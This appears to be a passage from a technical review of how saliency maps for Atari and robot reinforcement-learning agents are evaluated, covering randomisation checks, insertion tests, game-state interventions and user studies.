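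4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original, for example by the correlation between the two rankings of the pixels.

If the map stays the same when the network's weights are randomized, it cannot depend on what the network learned. Plain gradient maps changed, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, did not change. In maps that multiply gradient by brightness, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar, but the correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost immediately.

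Passing this test proves little. A program that used the network's weights only to seed a random number generator would pass, because it would draw a completely different map at every step of the randomisation. Failing is also less conclusive than it first seemed, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result depends on the images. Guided backpropagation passes in tasks where each image contains several objects and only one determines the label. When an image contains a single object, a correct map looks much like an outline of the object, so similarity between maps is weak evidence of a fault. Researchers still use the test, but with more caution. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), which proposes new saliency methods for image classifiers, treats it as one diagnostic among several and reports that the maps from one of its own methods hardly change under randomisation.

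Huber and colleagues ran the test on agents. They trained one deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that estimates a Q-value for each action, on each of four Atari games: Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. They then compared five saliency methods on 1,000 states from each game. Two of the methods, Greydanus and colleagues' blur method and SARFA, come from research on agents. The other three come from image classification:

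- Occlusion covers one small patch at a time with a plain colour and records how far the Q-value of the chosen action falls.
- RISE hides many random areas at once and gives each pixel the average output over the runs in which it was visible.
- LIME divides the frame into segments, hides random combinations of them, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs.

Most of the maps changed substantially when the weights did. LIME's maps remained highly similar on one measure, which compares edges, but Huber and colleagues attribute this to the borders between segments, which stay in the same place whatever the network does.

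The blur method had a more serious problem, because its maps barely changed when the output layer's weights were randomized. That layer turns the network's internal activity into a value for each action, so a map that doesn't depend on its weights can hardly explain the choice of action. To find the cause, Huber and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference. The original score adds up the squared changes in all the outputs. When they used only the change in the chosen action's output instead, the maps depended much more strongly on the output layer.

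They suggest that the original score picks up a general disturbance of the output layer. A short calculation supports this. Suppose a blur changes the activity of the last hidden layer by $\Delta h$. If $W$ is the matrix of output weights, the outputs change by $W \Delta h$. When the entries of $W$ are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and there are $m$ actions, the average score is

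$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert W \Delta h \rVert^2\Big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\, m\, \sigma^2 \lVert \Delta h \rVert^2 .$$

A patch that disturbs the hidden layer twice as much gets four times the score on average, even without learned weights. But the change in a single output can be positive or negative, depending on that action's weights, so randomising those weights scrambles the map.

Huber and colleagues present this as the first computational evidence for Puri and colleagues' criticism that the blur score takes all actions into account. It supports only half of the criticism, because the repaired score would still mark the white queen in the chess example.

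### Uncovering a hidden input

Randomisation can expose a method that ignores the network, but it cannot show that the pixels at the top of a map matter most. Insertion tests this directly. In Huber and colleagues' version, it works as follows:

1. Cover the whole input with a filling, either black or random noise.
2. Uncover the 84 pixels with the highest salience, about 1.2% of the input.
3. Run the network and record its output for the action that the agent chose when it saw everything.
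4. Uncover the next 84 pixels, and repeat until the whole input is visible.
5. Plot the recorded outputs and measure the area under the curve.

If the map ranks the pixels well, the output should recover early and the area should be large. With invented numbers, and outputs divided by the output for the full frame:

| Share of the input uncovered | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
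| Good map | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.78 |
| Poor map | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.35 |

Deletion works in reverse, starting with the full frame and covering the most salient pixels first, so a good map gives a small area under the curve. Huber and colleagues left it out because it is too similar to how perturbation methods make their maps.

The two tests can disagree about the same map. Suppose a Pong agent can play equally well from the ball or from the opponent's paddle, and a map ranks the ball first and that paddle last. The map does well under insertion because the output recovers as soon as the ball appears, but badly under deletion because covering the ball changes nothing while the paddle is still visible. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that any two of three published fidelity measures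 can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. One of the three keeps only the selected features, and another deletes them. They conclude that "reflects the model" is an incomplete requirement, and that whoever picks a test has to justify it by what the explanation is for. They study letters that tell people why a bank refused them credit, but the argument applies equally to agents.

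### Results on four Atari games

Huber and colleagues measured two outputs. The Q-value of the chosen action mostly reflects how good the situation is, so they used it to test whether a map captures the state value. They used the advantage to test whether the map captures the choice of action. With two fillings, this gives each method four scores per game. Here are the averages for most of the methods on Ms. Pac-Man, along with those for random maps:

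| Method | Q-value, black filling | Q-value, random filling | Advantage, black filling | Advantage, random filling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occlusion, black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion, grey patches | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| SARFA, black circles | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blur | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Greydanus and colleagues' blur method | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
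| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Random maps | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

When the test uses black filling, occlusion with black patches scores 3.08 and random maps score 0.53. When the test uses random filling, occlusion with black patches scores only 0.54, below the 0.85 for random maps, which contain no information about the agent. Occlusion with grey patches shows the reverse pattern, scoring 2.98 with random filling and 0.32 with black filling.

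No method scored best on every test, partly because the Q-value and the advantage are different outputs. With black filling, SARFA had the best advantage score in three of the four games, which fits its purpose of explaining a choice. Occlusion had the best Q-value score in Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite. RISE came closest to working everywhere, but it was far behind SARFA on the advantage with black filling. Most of these patterns did not hold in Breakout, where versions of LIME did best.

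The other reason is the filling. With random filling, no method in the main comparison beat random maps on the advantage in Frostbite or Space Invaders. This could mean that all the maps are wrong, or that an agent's advantages are meaningless on a screen full of noise.

The size of the scores points to the second possibility. Huber and colleagues divided each Q-value by its value for the full frame, so every curve ends at 1. An area of 3.08 therefore implies that the agent valued partly covered frames about three times as highly, on average, as the real ones. A map scores higher on this test if it leads the network to overestimate Q-values, but that does not make it a better explanation. Some of the excess may come from the division, since the Q-values on Ms. Pac-Man were around 1 in some states and around 50 in others. In some states, the agents valued even a fully covered screen more highly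 than the real one. The results also vary a lot between states (the 3.08 has a standard deviation of 3.2), and because there was only one agent per game, they may not hold for another agent trained in the same way.

### When the map and the test use the same filling

The reversal on Ms. Pac-Man suggests that the test is circular. Occlusion with black patches identifies where adding black lowers the Q-value most. Insertion with black filling then removes the black from those places first and measures whether the Q-value rises. The map and the test measure almost the same effect, so a good score mainly confirms that the agent is sensitive to black patches. It does not show that the agent relies on the same pixels in normal play.

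In a game with a dark background, a black patch over empty space changes almost nothing, so occlusion with black patches ranks the background last. When the test fills the screen with random noise, the noise over the background may disturb the network most, but this ranking leaves it in place until the end. A grey patch does change a dark background, and random noise averages to roughly grey over a small area, which may be why grey patches did so well with random filling.

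Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations of settings, hoping to find some that worked with both black and random filling. They chose among them by insertion score on ten states, averaged over the two fillings. Although the methods were tuned on the test itself, they did well on only part of it. Blurring did not solve the problem either, since it worked best with random filling and poorly with black.

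*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the problem is not specific to neural networks. For example, in a model that computes $x_1 + 3x_2$, with $x_1 = 0.9$ and $x_2 = 0.1$, setting a feature to zero changes the output by 0.9 for the first feature and 0.3 for the second. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes it by 0.5 and 1.5 on average. The first feature therefore matters more when features are set to zero and the second matters more when noise is added, and both rankings are correct. For linear models, Picard and colleagues prove that setting features to zero favours occlusion, RISE and gradient times input in the deletion test, whereas uniform noise favours plain gradients and SmoothGrad.

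Testing each map with a different filling from the one used to make it would remove the circularity, but a low score could then mean either that the map is wrong or that the agent reacts differently to the two fillings.

### Newer work on the tests

Most recent work on this problem concerns classifiers. Picard and colleagues tried 11 fillings on networks that label photographs. The ranking of methods under deletion changed with the filling. The ranking was more stable under insertion, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike anything in the training data. This casts doubt on Huber and colleagues' benchmark, which relies on insertion and starts from screens that never appear in the games.

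Picard and colleagues tested existing ways of filling in the removed parts of an image and found that none both removed information and kept the image familiar to the network. Using a generative model to paint in a plausible background also fails, because it can put back the information that was removed. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, for example, the model replaces the snow with more snow. Picard and colleagues got a better compromise by filling in from an image designed to produce no activity in the network's second-to-last layer. This image has to be made separately for each network, and they did not test the method on agents.

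In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) found that a deletion test with black filling barely separated saliency methods from a random order in a classifier of breast scans. The methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, where lower is better, and a random order scored 0.355. When they instead blocked the network's attention layers from reading the chosen patches, the methods scored between 0.336 and 0.447, against 0.512 for a random order. Blocking attention avoids the need for a filling, but it works only for networks that process an image as separate patches, which a standard DQN does not.

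*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a different common test for agents, which removes the features that an explanation marks as critical and measures how much worse the agent performs. In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) apply this test to a robot-control network in simulation. They divide each task into phases and score each type of input (two cameras, readings of the robot's own position, and the written instruction) in each phase. To test a ranking, they replace the highest-ranked inputs with an average value, run the whole task again and record whether the robot succeeds. Each replacement can change the robot's next observations, an effect that a test on single frames doesn't measure.

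Across 30 tasks, their ranking scored 0.81 on deletion, where higher means a greater loss of success. A ranking based on how much each replacement changed the robot's immediate action scored 0.67, and a random ranking scored 0.28. The choice of filling also mattered less than in the Atari benchmark. Rankings made with average values, grey, blur and noise correlated with each other at 0.73 to 0.82.

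The comparison is itself circular, though, because Kim and Park's method scores inputs by their effect on success when the task is run again, and the test measures that same effect with the same filling. A ranking by effect on the immediate action could be faithful to the network and still score worse on this test, because a large change in one movement may not make the robot fail. The stable rankings are also for whole cameras and phases, so they don't show that pixel maps would be equally stable.

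## Testing claims about what an agent has learned

The quickest way to score in Breakout is to knock out one column of the brick wall. The ball can then slip through the gap, which researchers call a tunnel, and bounce around above the wall, hitting many bricks in a short time. Suppose a saliency map marks a half-finished tunnel as the ball approaches the paddle. If the map has high fidelity, those pixels influenced the network's output on that frame. A map of one frame can't show that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels, because that claim also covers boards where the tunnel is somewhere else.

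Atrey and colleagues checked how often researchers test their claims about what an agent has learned. They searched 90 papers and collected 46 claims from 11 of them. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with a further experiment.

Annasamy and Sycara ran two of those three experiments. Their maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its routes, so they added a pellet next to a route from training. The agent carried on without eating it. In Space Invaders, they turned a triangular formation of ships upside down. The agent still shot from the left and failed to clear the ships. In the third experiment, Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen was low. They watched it play several more games, and it mostly died of suffocation.

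The count may be slightly harsh. It includes a claim by Mott and colleagues about Seaquest as untested, although they tested something similar when they pasted extra fish into the game. Even so, most of the explanations had no support beyond the map and the agent's ordinary play.

Some claims would be hard to test. For example, Atrey and colleagues see no clear way to disprove the claim that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. A narrower claim would be testable, such as that the agent fires at divers as often as at enemies in the same position.

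### Claims that can fail

Atrey and colleagues recommend stating each claim in a fixed form:

$$\{\text{concepts } X\} \text{ salient} \implies \text{agent has learned } \{\text{representation } R\} \text{, resulting in } \{\text{behaviour } B\}$$

For the tunnel, $X$ is the bricks, $R$ is the ability to identify a partly complete tunnel, and $B$ is moving the paddle to hit the ball towards it. The arrow can't be a logical implication, since the bricks could be salient under many other representations. The form is useful because it separates parts of the claim that need different evidence. A saliency map is evidence about $X$, but testing $B$ requires a record of what the agent does, and testing $R$ requires trying the agent in new situations or examining the network's internals.

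To test a claim, they change the situation and see whether the predicted pattern survives. They distinguish three kinds of change:

| Intervention | Game state | Concept being tested | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distortion | Unchanged | Unchanged | Adding noise to the image |
| Semantics-preserving | Changed | Unchanged | Replacing the board with its mirror image |
| Fat-hand | Changed | Changed by accident | Moving the player to a new position |

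Most saliency methods distort the pixels of a frame. For their tests, Atrey and colleagues instead wanted semantics-preserving interventions on the game state. These are hard to make in the original Atari games because the source code is not public. *ToyBox* (Foley, Tosch and colleagues, 2018) reimplements several of the games so that a researcher can pause play, edit the position of any object and resume. The game then draws the new frame itself.

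Altering a game to test an agent can produce frames unlike any it saw in training. Atrey and colleagues shifted the Breakout wall sideways by a number of pixels, which puts the bricks where the game never has them unless the shift is a whole brick wide. Mirror images avoid this problem if the wall is symmetrical.

### The tunnel in Breakout

Greydanus and colleagues had expected possible tunnel sites to be salient from early in the game. Instead, their value map was fairly inactive until the far left of the wall became salient within a span of 20 frames. That area stayed salient for the next 70 frames. They concluded that the agent enters and leaves a "tunneling mode" within a single frame, and that it appears to learn the value of tunnelling during training. *Graying the black box* (2016) had already described a DQN agent that carved a tunnel on the left and did not stop until the tunnel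 was finished.

Atrey and colleagues tested the broader claim that an agent aims at tunnels. They trained an agent with A2C, an algorithm that learns a policy and a value estimate together, and chose a frame in which the tunnel was highly salient. The tunnel became less salient when they shifted the wall to the left and more salient when they shifted it to the right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left along with the bricks, but the salience pattern still did not carry over to the new tunnel. They concluded that location accounts for at least part of the salience.

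The argument assumes that if the agent has learned to recognise tunnels, any tunnel should be about equally salient. This is too strict, because an agent that understood tunnels perfectly might still ignore one it could not reach with its next shot. Moving the ball and paddle reduces this problem, but a shift to the far left also changes how the ball will bounce off the side wall. A mirror image of the whole board is a better test, and the salience was not symmetrical under that test either.

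That leaves two explanations. The map may be unfaithful to the network, or it may faithfully show a network that responds to a gap in one place and has no general idea of tunnels. Salience alone can't decide between them, but recording where the agent sends the ball would help:

| | Ball goes to the moved tunnel | Ball goes to the usual place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moved tunnel is salient | Agent probably aims at tunnels in general | Tunnel influences the output but does not guide the ball |
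| Moved tunnel is not salient | Map probably misses what guides the ball | Agent has a habit tied to one place, and the map may be faithful |

Atrey and colleagues did not report where their agent sent the ball, but Foley and colleagues had run a test of this kind on two other agents. They trained them with PPO, another algorithm that learns a policy directly, for 10 million and 50 million steps. For each brick, they removed all the others in its column, so that one more hit would complete a tunnel. Then they measured how long the agent took to hit that brick, over 30 trials per brick.

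An agent that aimed at tunnels should have finished them quickly anywhere on the board. But the agent with less training tended to send the ball to the right side, and the agent with more training tended to send it to the centre column, regardless of where the tunnel was. Median times to finish a tunnel ranged from 17 to 400 steps. The agent with more training still averaged 777 of a possible 864 points, so a high score does not require a general ability to make tunnels.

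This result favours the bottom right cell of the table, but with some doubt, because the agents in the two studies were trained differently. Foley and colleagues also found that their agents were slow to hit many of the bricks, even when the brick was the only one left on the board, so the agents may have failed to finish tunnels because they aim badly. The earlier accounts could still be partly right. Both describe a tunnel on the left, and "The agent has learned to make a tunnel on the left" could be true of those agents.

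Nikulin and colleagues suggested that one of their agents has no concept of digging a tunnel and strikes wherever it has already struck. That explanation doesn't fit Foley and colleagues' agents either, since they often ignored columns that were almost gone.

None of these experiments tests the representation directly. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes, but does not carry out, a direct test for Breakout. Researchers would look in the network's internal activity for information about which bricks the agent plans to remove over the next ten hits. They would then alter that activity to try to make the agent drill a hole where they chose. If the agent drilled there, the representation would be guiding its play. The method may need adapting for networks that don't store such information in a simple form.

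### The score and the enemies in Amidar

Amidar is a game like Pac-Man in which the player has to cover every passage while avoiding enemies. In Atrey and colleagues' saliency maps, the displayed score was often as salient as the player. One possible reason is that the game is deterministic, so the agent could use the score to look up its next move. Atrey and colleagues tested this by resetting the displayed score to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, or making it count down from 3,000.

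Every change to the game altered how much reward the agent collected, usually because the agent died early. But the salience of the display varied over time in almost the same way as in the unaltered game. With object saliency, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in salience ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, so one accounted for at most about 7.5% of the variation in the other.

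Atrey and colleagues state that these correlations were insignificant for all but one of the changes, but their appendix shows that only the weakest of the four (0.041) was insignificant. The p-values mean little, because they match a calculation that treats 1,000 consecutive time steps as independent. The researchers also set salience to zero after the agent died and kept its reward fixed, which alone could produce some correlation. Their main point, that the link is weak, still holds.

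This case still offers some support for saliency maps, because they marked the score display and changing the display affected how the agent played. But the maps could not show how the agent used the score. A frozen score and a random score can influence the network equally strongly while pushing it towards different actions. The experiment suggests that the agent relies on the score, but it doesn't establish the lookup-table explanation, since unfamiliar numbers might disrupt the agent's play for other reasons.

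The third case tested an impression from watching the maps that enemies are more salient when they are close to the player. This would fit an agent that has learned to spot and avoid nearby enemies. Over 1,000 frames, Atrey and colleagues found no overall relationship between distance and object saliency. That conclusion is a little too strong, because one of the five enemies had a correlation of −0.275. (They print −0.298 for another enemy, but its p-value of 0.35 suggests a misprint for −0.030.) With the blur method, all five correlations were negative, between −0.19 and −0.32, so nearby enemies were slightly more salient.

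They then moved salient enemies closer to the player or further away. The correlations were between −0.06 and 0.04 with object saliency, and the blur method also gave mostly insignificant results. The weak pattern in ordinary play therefore probably had some other cause, such as where on the board the enemies tend to be when they are close.

Here too, the maps may have been faithful. *Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) tested another A2C agent on Amidar, where enemies normally move in fixed loops. In the tests, some enemies instead wandered at random or chased the player. When the enemies started nearby, the agent escaped by jumping past them. Without jumps, it died quickly unless the enemies followed their usual loops. Tosch and colleagues suggest that agents had memorised the enemies' paths more than they had learned to avoid enemies. Such an agent would make little use of its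 distance from an enemy, so a faithful map would show no effect of distance.

### Easier games as a test

An agent may fail after an intervention simply because the new situation is harder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* addresses this by making games easier. The researchers modify Atari games by overwriting values in the console's memory. In one version of Pong, the opponent's paddle stays still while the ball travels towards the agent. Everything remains visible, but the paddle's position no longer indicates the ball's height.

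Agents play worse in this version, which is better evidence of a shortcut than their failure when the opponent is invisible, because here the agent still sees both paddles and a ball. Delfosse and colleagues also corrected the fault in their object-based agents by removing the relation between the two paddles, which forced the agents to rely on the ball.

To check that the altered games were easier, the researchers recruited about 130 people and tested them on 15 games, each with one variation. People improved on 13. IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel-based agents, lost more than half its performance on 10. Greater difficulty can't explain most of these failures, but not all of them reveal a specific shortcut. Some variations only change colours, and a network may be sensitive to colours it has never seen.

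### Salience per object, tracked through training

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but not for explaining behaviour. Beylier and colleagues accept much of this criticism and try to add the missing checks to the method. They track salience totals for objects with several saliency methods, and they also compare agents trained under different conditions and test how the agents behave.

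Their main measure starts from relevance propagation. For an object $o$, they calculate

$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \sum_{k \in S} R_k(x) \sum_{p \in o} R_p^{(k)}(x)$$

Here $X$ is a set of 50 inputs, and $S$ contains the neurons in the last hidden layer that together hold at least 90% of that layer's relevance. $R_k$ is the relevance of neuron $k$ to the output, and $R_p^{(k)}$ is the relevance of pixel $p$ to that neuron. In an invented example, two neurons have relevances of 0.6 and 0.3, and the ball's pixels account for 0.5 of the first neuron's activity and 0.2 of the second's. The ball's total is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.36. The researchers express each total as a share of the salience on all the labelled objects and compare the shares.

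The 50 inputs stay the same throughout training, so any change in an agent's profile must come from its weights. A map that merely traced edges in the image would not change. However, keeping the inputs fixed does not make the absolute shares reliable. When the researchers doubled the size of the ball in Pong, the ball's share was higher even before training began.

In Breakout, all agents shifted salience from the bricks and the on-screen score to the ball and the paddle early in training, before their performance improved much. The share of salience on the bricks later rose to about 60% for DQN and for QR-DQN, a variant that predicts a distribution of returns instead of an average, but stayed at about 20% for A2C and PPO.

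The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks. At points during training, DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly all their reward, while A2C and PPO played about as well as before. Changing a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above had no measurable effect on any of them. Because the researchers intervened on the image, the results show that DQN and QR-DQN depend on how the bricks look. But the link between a high share and fragility is still a correlation across four algorithms that differ in many other ways.

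A further experiment makes the link between salience and robustness more convincing. DQN and QR-DQN learn from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that they reuse. The researchers varied its size from 100 to 1,000,000 steps without changing the algorithm. Larger buffers raised the share of salience on the bricks from about 25% to about 60%, and DQN agents with smaller buffers coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and each setting had only three agents. Buffer size affected both salience and robustness, but this doesn't prove that one predicts the other among agents with the same buffer size.

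Beylier and colleagues added a second ball to their own version of Pong. In one version it brought no reward, and in another the agent gained a point for hitting it and lost one for missing it. Most of the agents' ball salience was on the original ball in the first version and on the new ball in the second. The versions differed only in the reward and in how the new ball bounced, so the change in design caused the change in salience.

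To connect salience to behaviour, the researchers gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which the agent could reach only one of the balls. The agents most often went for the ball with the higher salience. Agents that received no reward for the second ball still had some salience on it and sometimes hit it. The salience and behaviour results agree well, but salience and choice are only correlated here, because the reward shaped both.

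Swapping the balls' colours and training new agents did not change the pattern. The researchers take this as evidence that the agents were not relying on pixel values, but it is a weak control. The game converts frames to grey before the agent receives them, and the usual conversion gives the two balls similar brightnesses, about 236 and 226 out of 255. The opponent also follows only the original ball, so an agent might tell the balls apart from the movement of the opponent's paddle.

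The last experiment uses a simulated arm with 26 muscles. A screen shows a colour, and the arm has to press the matching button. The agent receives images and proprioception, which is information about the position and movement of its own joints. When the buttons never moved, agents relied more on proprioception than on vision, perhaps because they had memorised where to reach.

The researchers trained other agents with buttons that shifted by 10 cm at random. These agents had significantly more salience on the buttons than agents trained with fixed buttons (p = 0.009, ten agents in each group). Plain gradients gave a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically conclusive. Moving the buttons was an intervention, so it probably caused the difference in salience. But the agents trained with moving buttons were also far worse at the task, with an average score of −4.5 against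 76.4, so some of the difference in salience may reflect how much they had learned. A direct test of memorisation would be to move the buttons for agents trained with fixed ones and see whether they miss.

The checks with other methods are also limited because, for gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring, Beylier and colleagues measured how pixels affected the last hidden layer instead of the agent's output. This leaves out the layer that turns the network's activity into a choice, a layer that Huber and colleagues found had little influence on blur maps. Agreement between the methods is therefore better evidence about what the network represents than about what determines its actions.

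### What the list of objects leaves out

The object list for Ms. Pac-Man contains the player, ghosts, fruit, lives and score, so the walls and pellets get no share of the salience. In the Pong experiments, gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring all put more than 60% of their salience on the background, which the object shares exclude. Some of this is probably salience from objects that spreads past their edges. A diffuse map can also assign salience to the wrong object, for example when the agent's paddle is close to its score display.

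Beylier and colleagues point out that object totals can also hide relations such as distances and speeds. They suggest combining their method with automatic segmentation, measures of relations, and interventions inside the network.

Tunnels are difficult for the same reason. The objects for Breakout are the ball, the paddle, the bricks and the score, whereas a tunnel is a gap in the bricks. Depending on how the labels treat gaps, salience on a tunnel counts either as background or toward the total for bricks. The 60% share for DQN therefore can't show whether those agents respond to tunnels, particular bricks or the whole wall.

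## Whether saliency maps help people understand agents

A saliency map can be accurate and still mislead its reader. In the chess position with the bishop move to b6, the older perturbation scores justifiably mark White's queen, but a player who takes the map as a hint about the move will look at the wrong piece.

People can also accept a map that has nothing to do with what they saw. Iyer and colleagues showed people clips of Ms. Pac-Man and asked whether a set of object saliency maps matched the clip. People answered this yes-or-no question correctly 56.5% of the time in the first half of the trials and 65.5% in the second. Unlike a map's fidelity to the network, its usefulness depends on the reader and the task, so researchers have to measure it with people.

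Only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning included a user study, according to a survey cited in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025). User studies also measure different outcomes. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between predicting an agent's next action, identifying its goal and completing a task, and separate all three from people's own ratings of an explanation. A saliency map can improve one of these outcomes and leave the others unchanged.

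### Choosing between agents

Greydanus and colleagues used their hint-pixel agents to find out whether maps help people spot a bad strategy. They showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one that had learned to rely on the hints and a control agent trained with random ones. The students answered questions, watched the same videos with saliency maps added, and answered again:

| Which agent has the more robust strategy? | Can't tell | Hint-pixel agent | Control agent |
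| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Video only | 16.1% | 48.4% | 35.5% |
| Video with maps | 16.1% | 25.8% | 58.1% |

After seeing the saliency maps, 18 students chose the control agent, up from 11. Before seeing the maps, 67.7% thought the hint-pixel agent mainly used the ball. Afterwards, 67.7% thought it mainly used the hint pixels.

The maps probably helped, but the study's design limits what we can conclude. Every student saw the maps second, and no group watched the plain videos twice, so a second look may account for some of the change. The fault was also unusually easy to see, because anyone who knows Breakout will find it odd that an agent relies on dots at the top of the screen. A Pong agent that relies on the opponent's paddle would look much less suspicious. Even with the hint pixels highlighted, 13 of the 31 students did not choose the control agent.

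Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, ran a larger test with separate groups. They trained one Ms. Pac-Man agent on the normal score, one only on eating power pills (which make the ghosts edible), and one with an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. The 133 participants, recruited online, watched short video summaries of each agent. For each pair of agents, participants chose the one they would want to play on their behalf, and they earned a small bonus if they picked the one that scored higher in the game.

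Half of the participants saw summaries of five randomly chosen moments, and the other half saw summaries of five key moments. To find key moments, a program scored each situation in a 10,000-step recording by the gap between the highest and second-highest Q-values. In the earlier Pong example, the gap is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 when the ball is approaching and close to zero when it is flying away. The program took the situations with the largest gaps, skipped any that were too similar to one it had already chosen, and added the ten steps before and after each. Some participants in each half also saw saliency maps laid over the video in green, made by a version of relevance propagation.

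| | Random moments | Random moments with maps | Key moments | Key moments with maps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct choices between agents | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Score for naming the objects that matter to the agents | 1.50 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| Satisfaction after analysing the agents (1 to 5) | 3.17 | 3.12 | 3.63 | 3.52 |

Without maps, showing people key moments rather than random ones significantly improved both their choice of agent (p = 0.014) and their naming of objects (p = 0.008). Maps made no significant difference to either. They may have helped people choose an agent when the moments were random (p = 0.062), but they made almost no difference when people saw key moments.

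The second row suggests that maps may do harm, a possibility the paper does not discuss. With random moments, adding maps halved the score for naming objects. Huber and colleagues tested only for improvement and got p = 0.965, so a test for harm on the same data would have given about 0.035. This is weak evidence, because nobody planned that test and it is one of several comparisons, but it is some reason to doubt that maps are at worst useless.

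Some of the comments suggest how a saliency map could mislead people. In pilot studies, people took widely spread highlighting as a sign of a good agent because the agent seemed to consider more information. The researchers attributed the spread to the agent not yet having learned what was important. Someone who reads maps this way could also choose the better agent for a bad reason, so a correct choice is only limited evidence of understanding.

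### Describing and predicting an agent

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, by Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, reports a study in which 124 people with no training in AI were asked to explain an agent. They watched it play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four areas of the map at each of 14 decision points. One group saw only the game, and the other three also saw saliency maps, reward bars, or both.

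Reward bars show what kinds of reward the agent expects from an action. The agent learns a separate Q-value for each of six types of reward, such as damage to enemy forts or damage to friendly ones, and the ordinary Q-value is their sum:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

In a made-up example, attacking one fort might score 90 for damage to enemies and −60 for later damage to friends, a total of 30. Attacking a second fort might score 50 and −10, a total of 40, so the agent chooses the second. The bars show that it gave up some damage to enemies to protect its friends, which the totals alone would not reveal.

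After the last decision, the participants described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions. Only the group with both maps and bars scored significantly higher than the group with neither (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, bars had a significant effect (p = 0.012) and maps did not (p = 0.086). The paper reports no direct test of the combined group against the group with bars alone, so these results don't prove that people need both.

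The bars also revealed a fault in the agent. It predicted penalties for damaging friends even when it attacked enemies, a leftover from random moves during training. Only eight participants noticed, and all eight had seen the bars. The evidence for maps is much weaker. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen maps, but seven or eight would be expected by chance because about half of all participants had seen maps.

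No type of explanation clearly helped participants predict the agent's attacks. They predicted each attack before seeing the explanation for it, so an explanation could only help with later decisions, and no group improved over time. At three of the decision points, the group with both maps and bars predicted worst and the group with neither predicted best. Each decision had 24 bars (six for each possible attack), with up to five maps per bar, and participants complained about the amount of information. The group with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. But at one decision where the agent's own health was important, everyone who had seen only bars predicted wrongly, while some participants in the group with both used the maps to predict correctly.

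Huber and colleagues also asked for written descriptions. Among people who saw key moments, the average score was 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without (p = 0.088). This result is about as strong as the pooled effect of maps in the strategy game. Even together, the two results may not be enough to conclude that maps have a small but real benefit.

However, the scoring makes it hard to rule out that people learned to repeat what the maps showed, whether or not it was true of the agents. The improvement came mainly from people writing that the agents relied on the area around Pac-Man, which the maps highlighted most. Two of the researchers had written the answer key in advance, and it counted this as correct for all three agents. They acknowledge that they had no independent way to establish what the agents relied on. Their randomisation test also showed that the maps depended too little on the network's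 last layers to distinguish one action from another.

Key moments had a clearer benefit, since people who saw them were more likely to identify what each agent was trying to achieve. Most participants who had maps did not mention them when justifying their answers. Those with AI expertise seemed to get more out of the maps, but each group had only four or five of them. A later paper, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), replaced the maps with reward bars because the maps had proved lacking, and reported significant benefits from both bars and summaries in two user studies.

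### Solving chess puzzles

Researchers have also tested whether maps help people with a task of their own. Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players with ratings between 1600 and 2000, which is the level of a good club player. Each puzzle came either without a map or with one made by SARFA or an older method:

| | No map | SARFA | Greydanus and colleagues' method | Iyer and colleagues' method |
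| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Puzzles solved | 56.67% | 72.41% | 40.84% | 24.60% |
| Average time in seconds | 77.53 | 67.02 | 70.95 | 102.26 |

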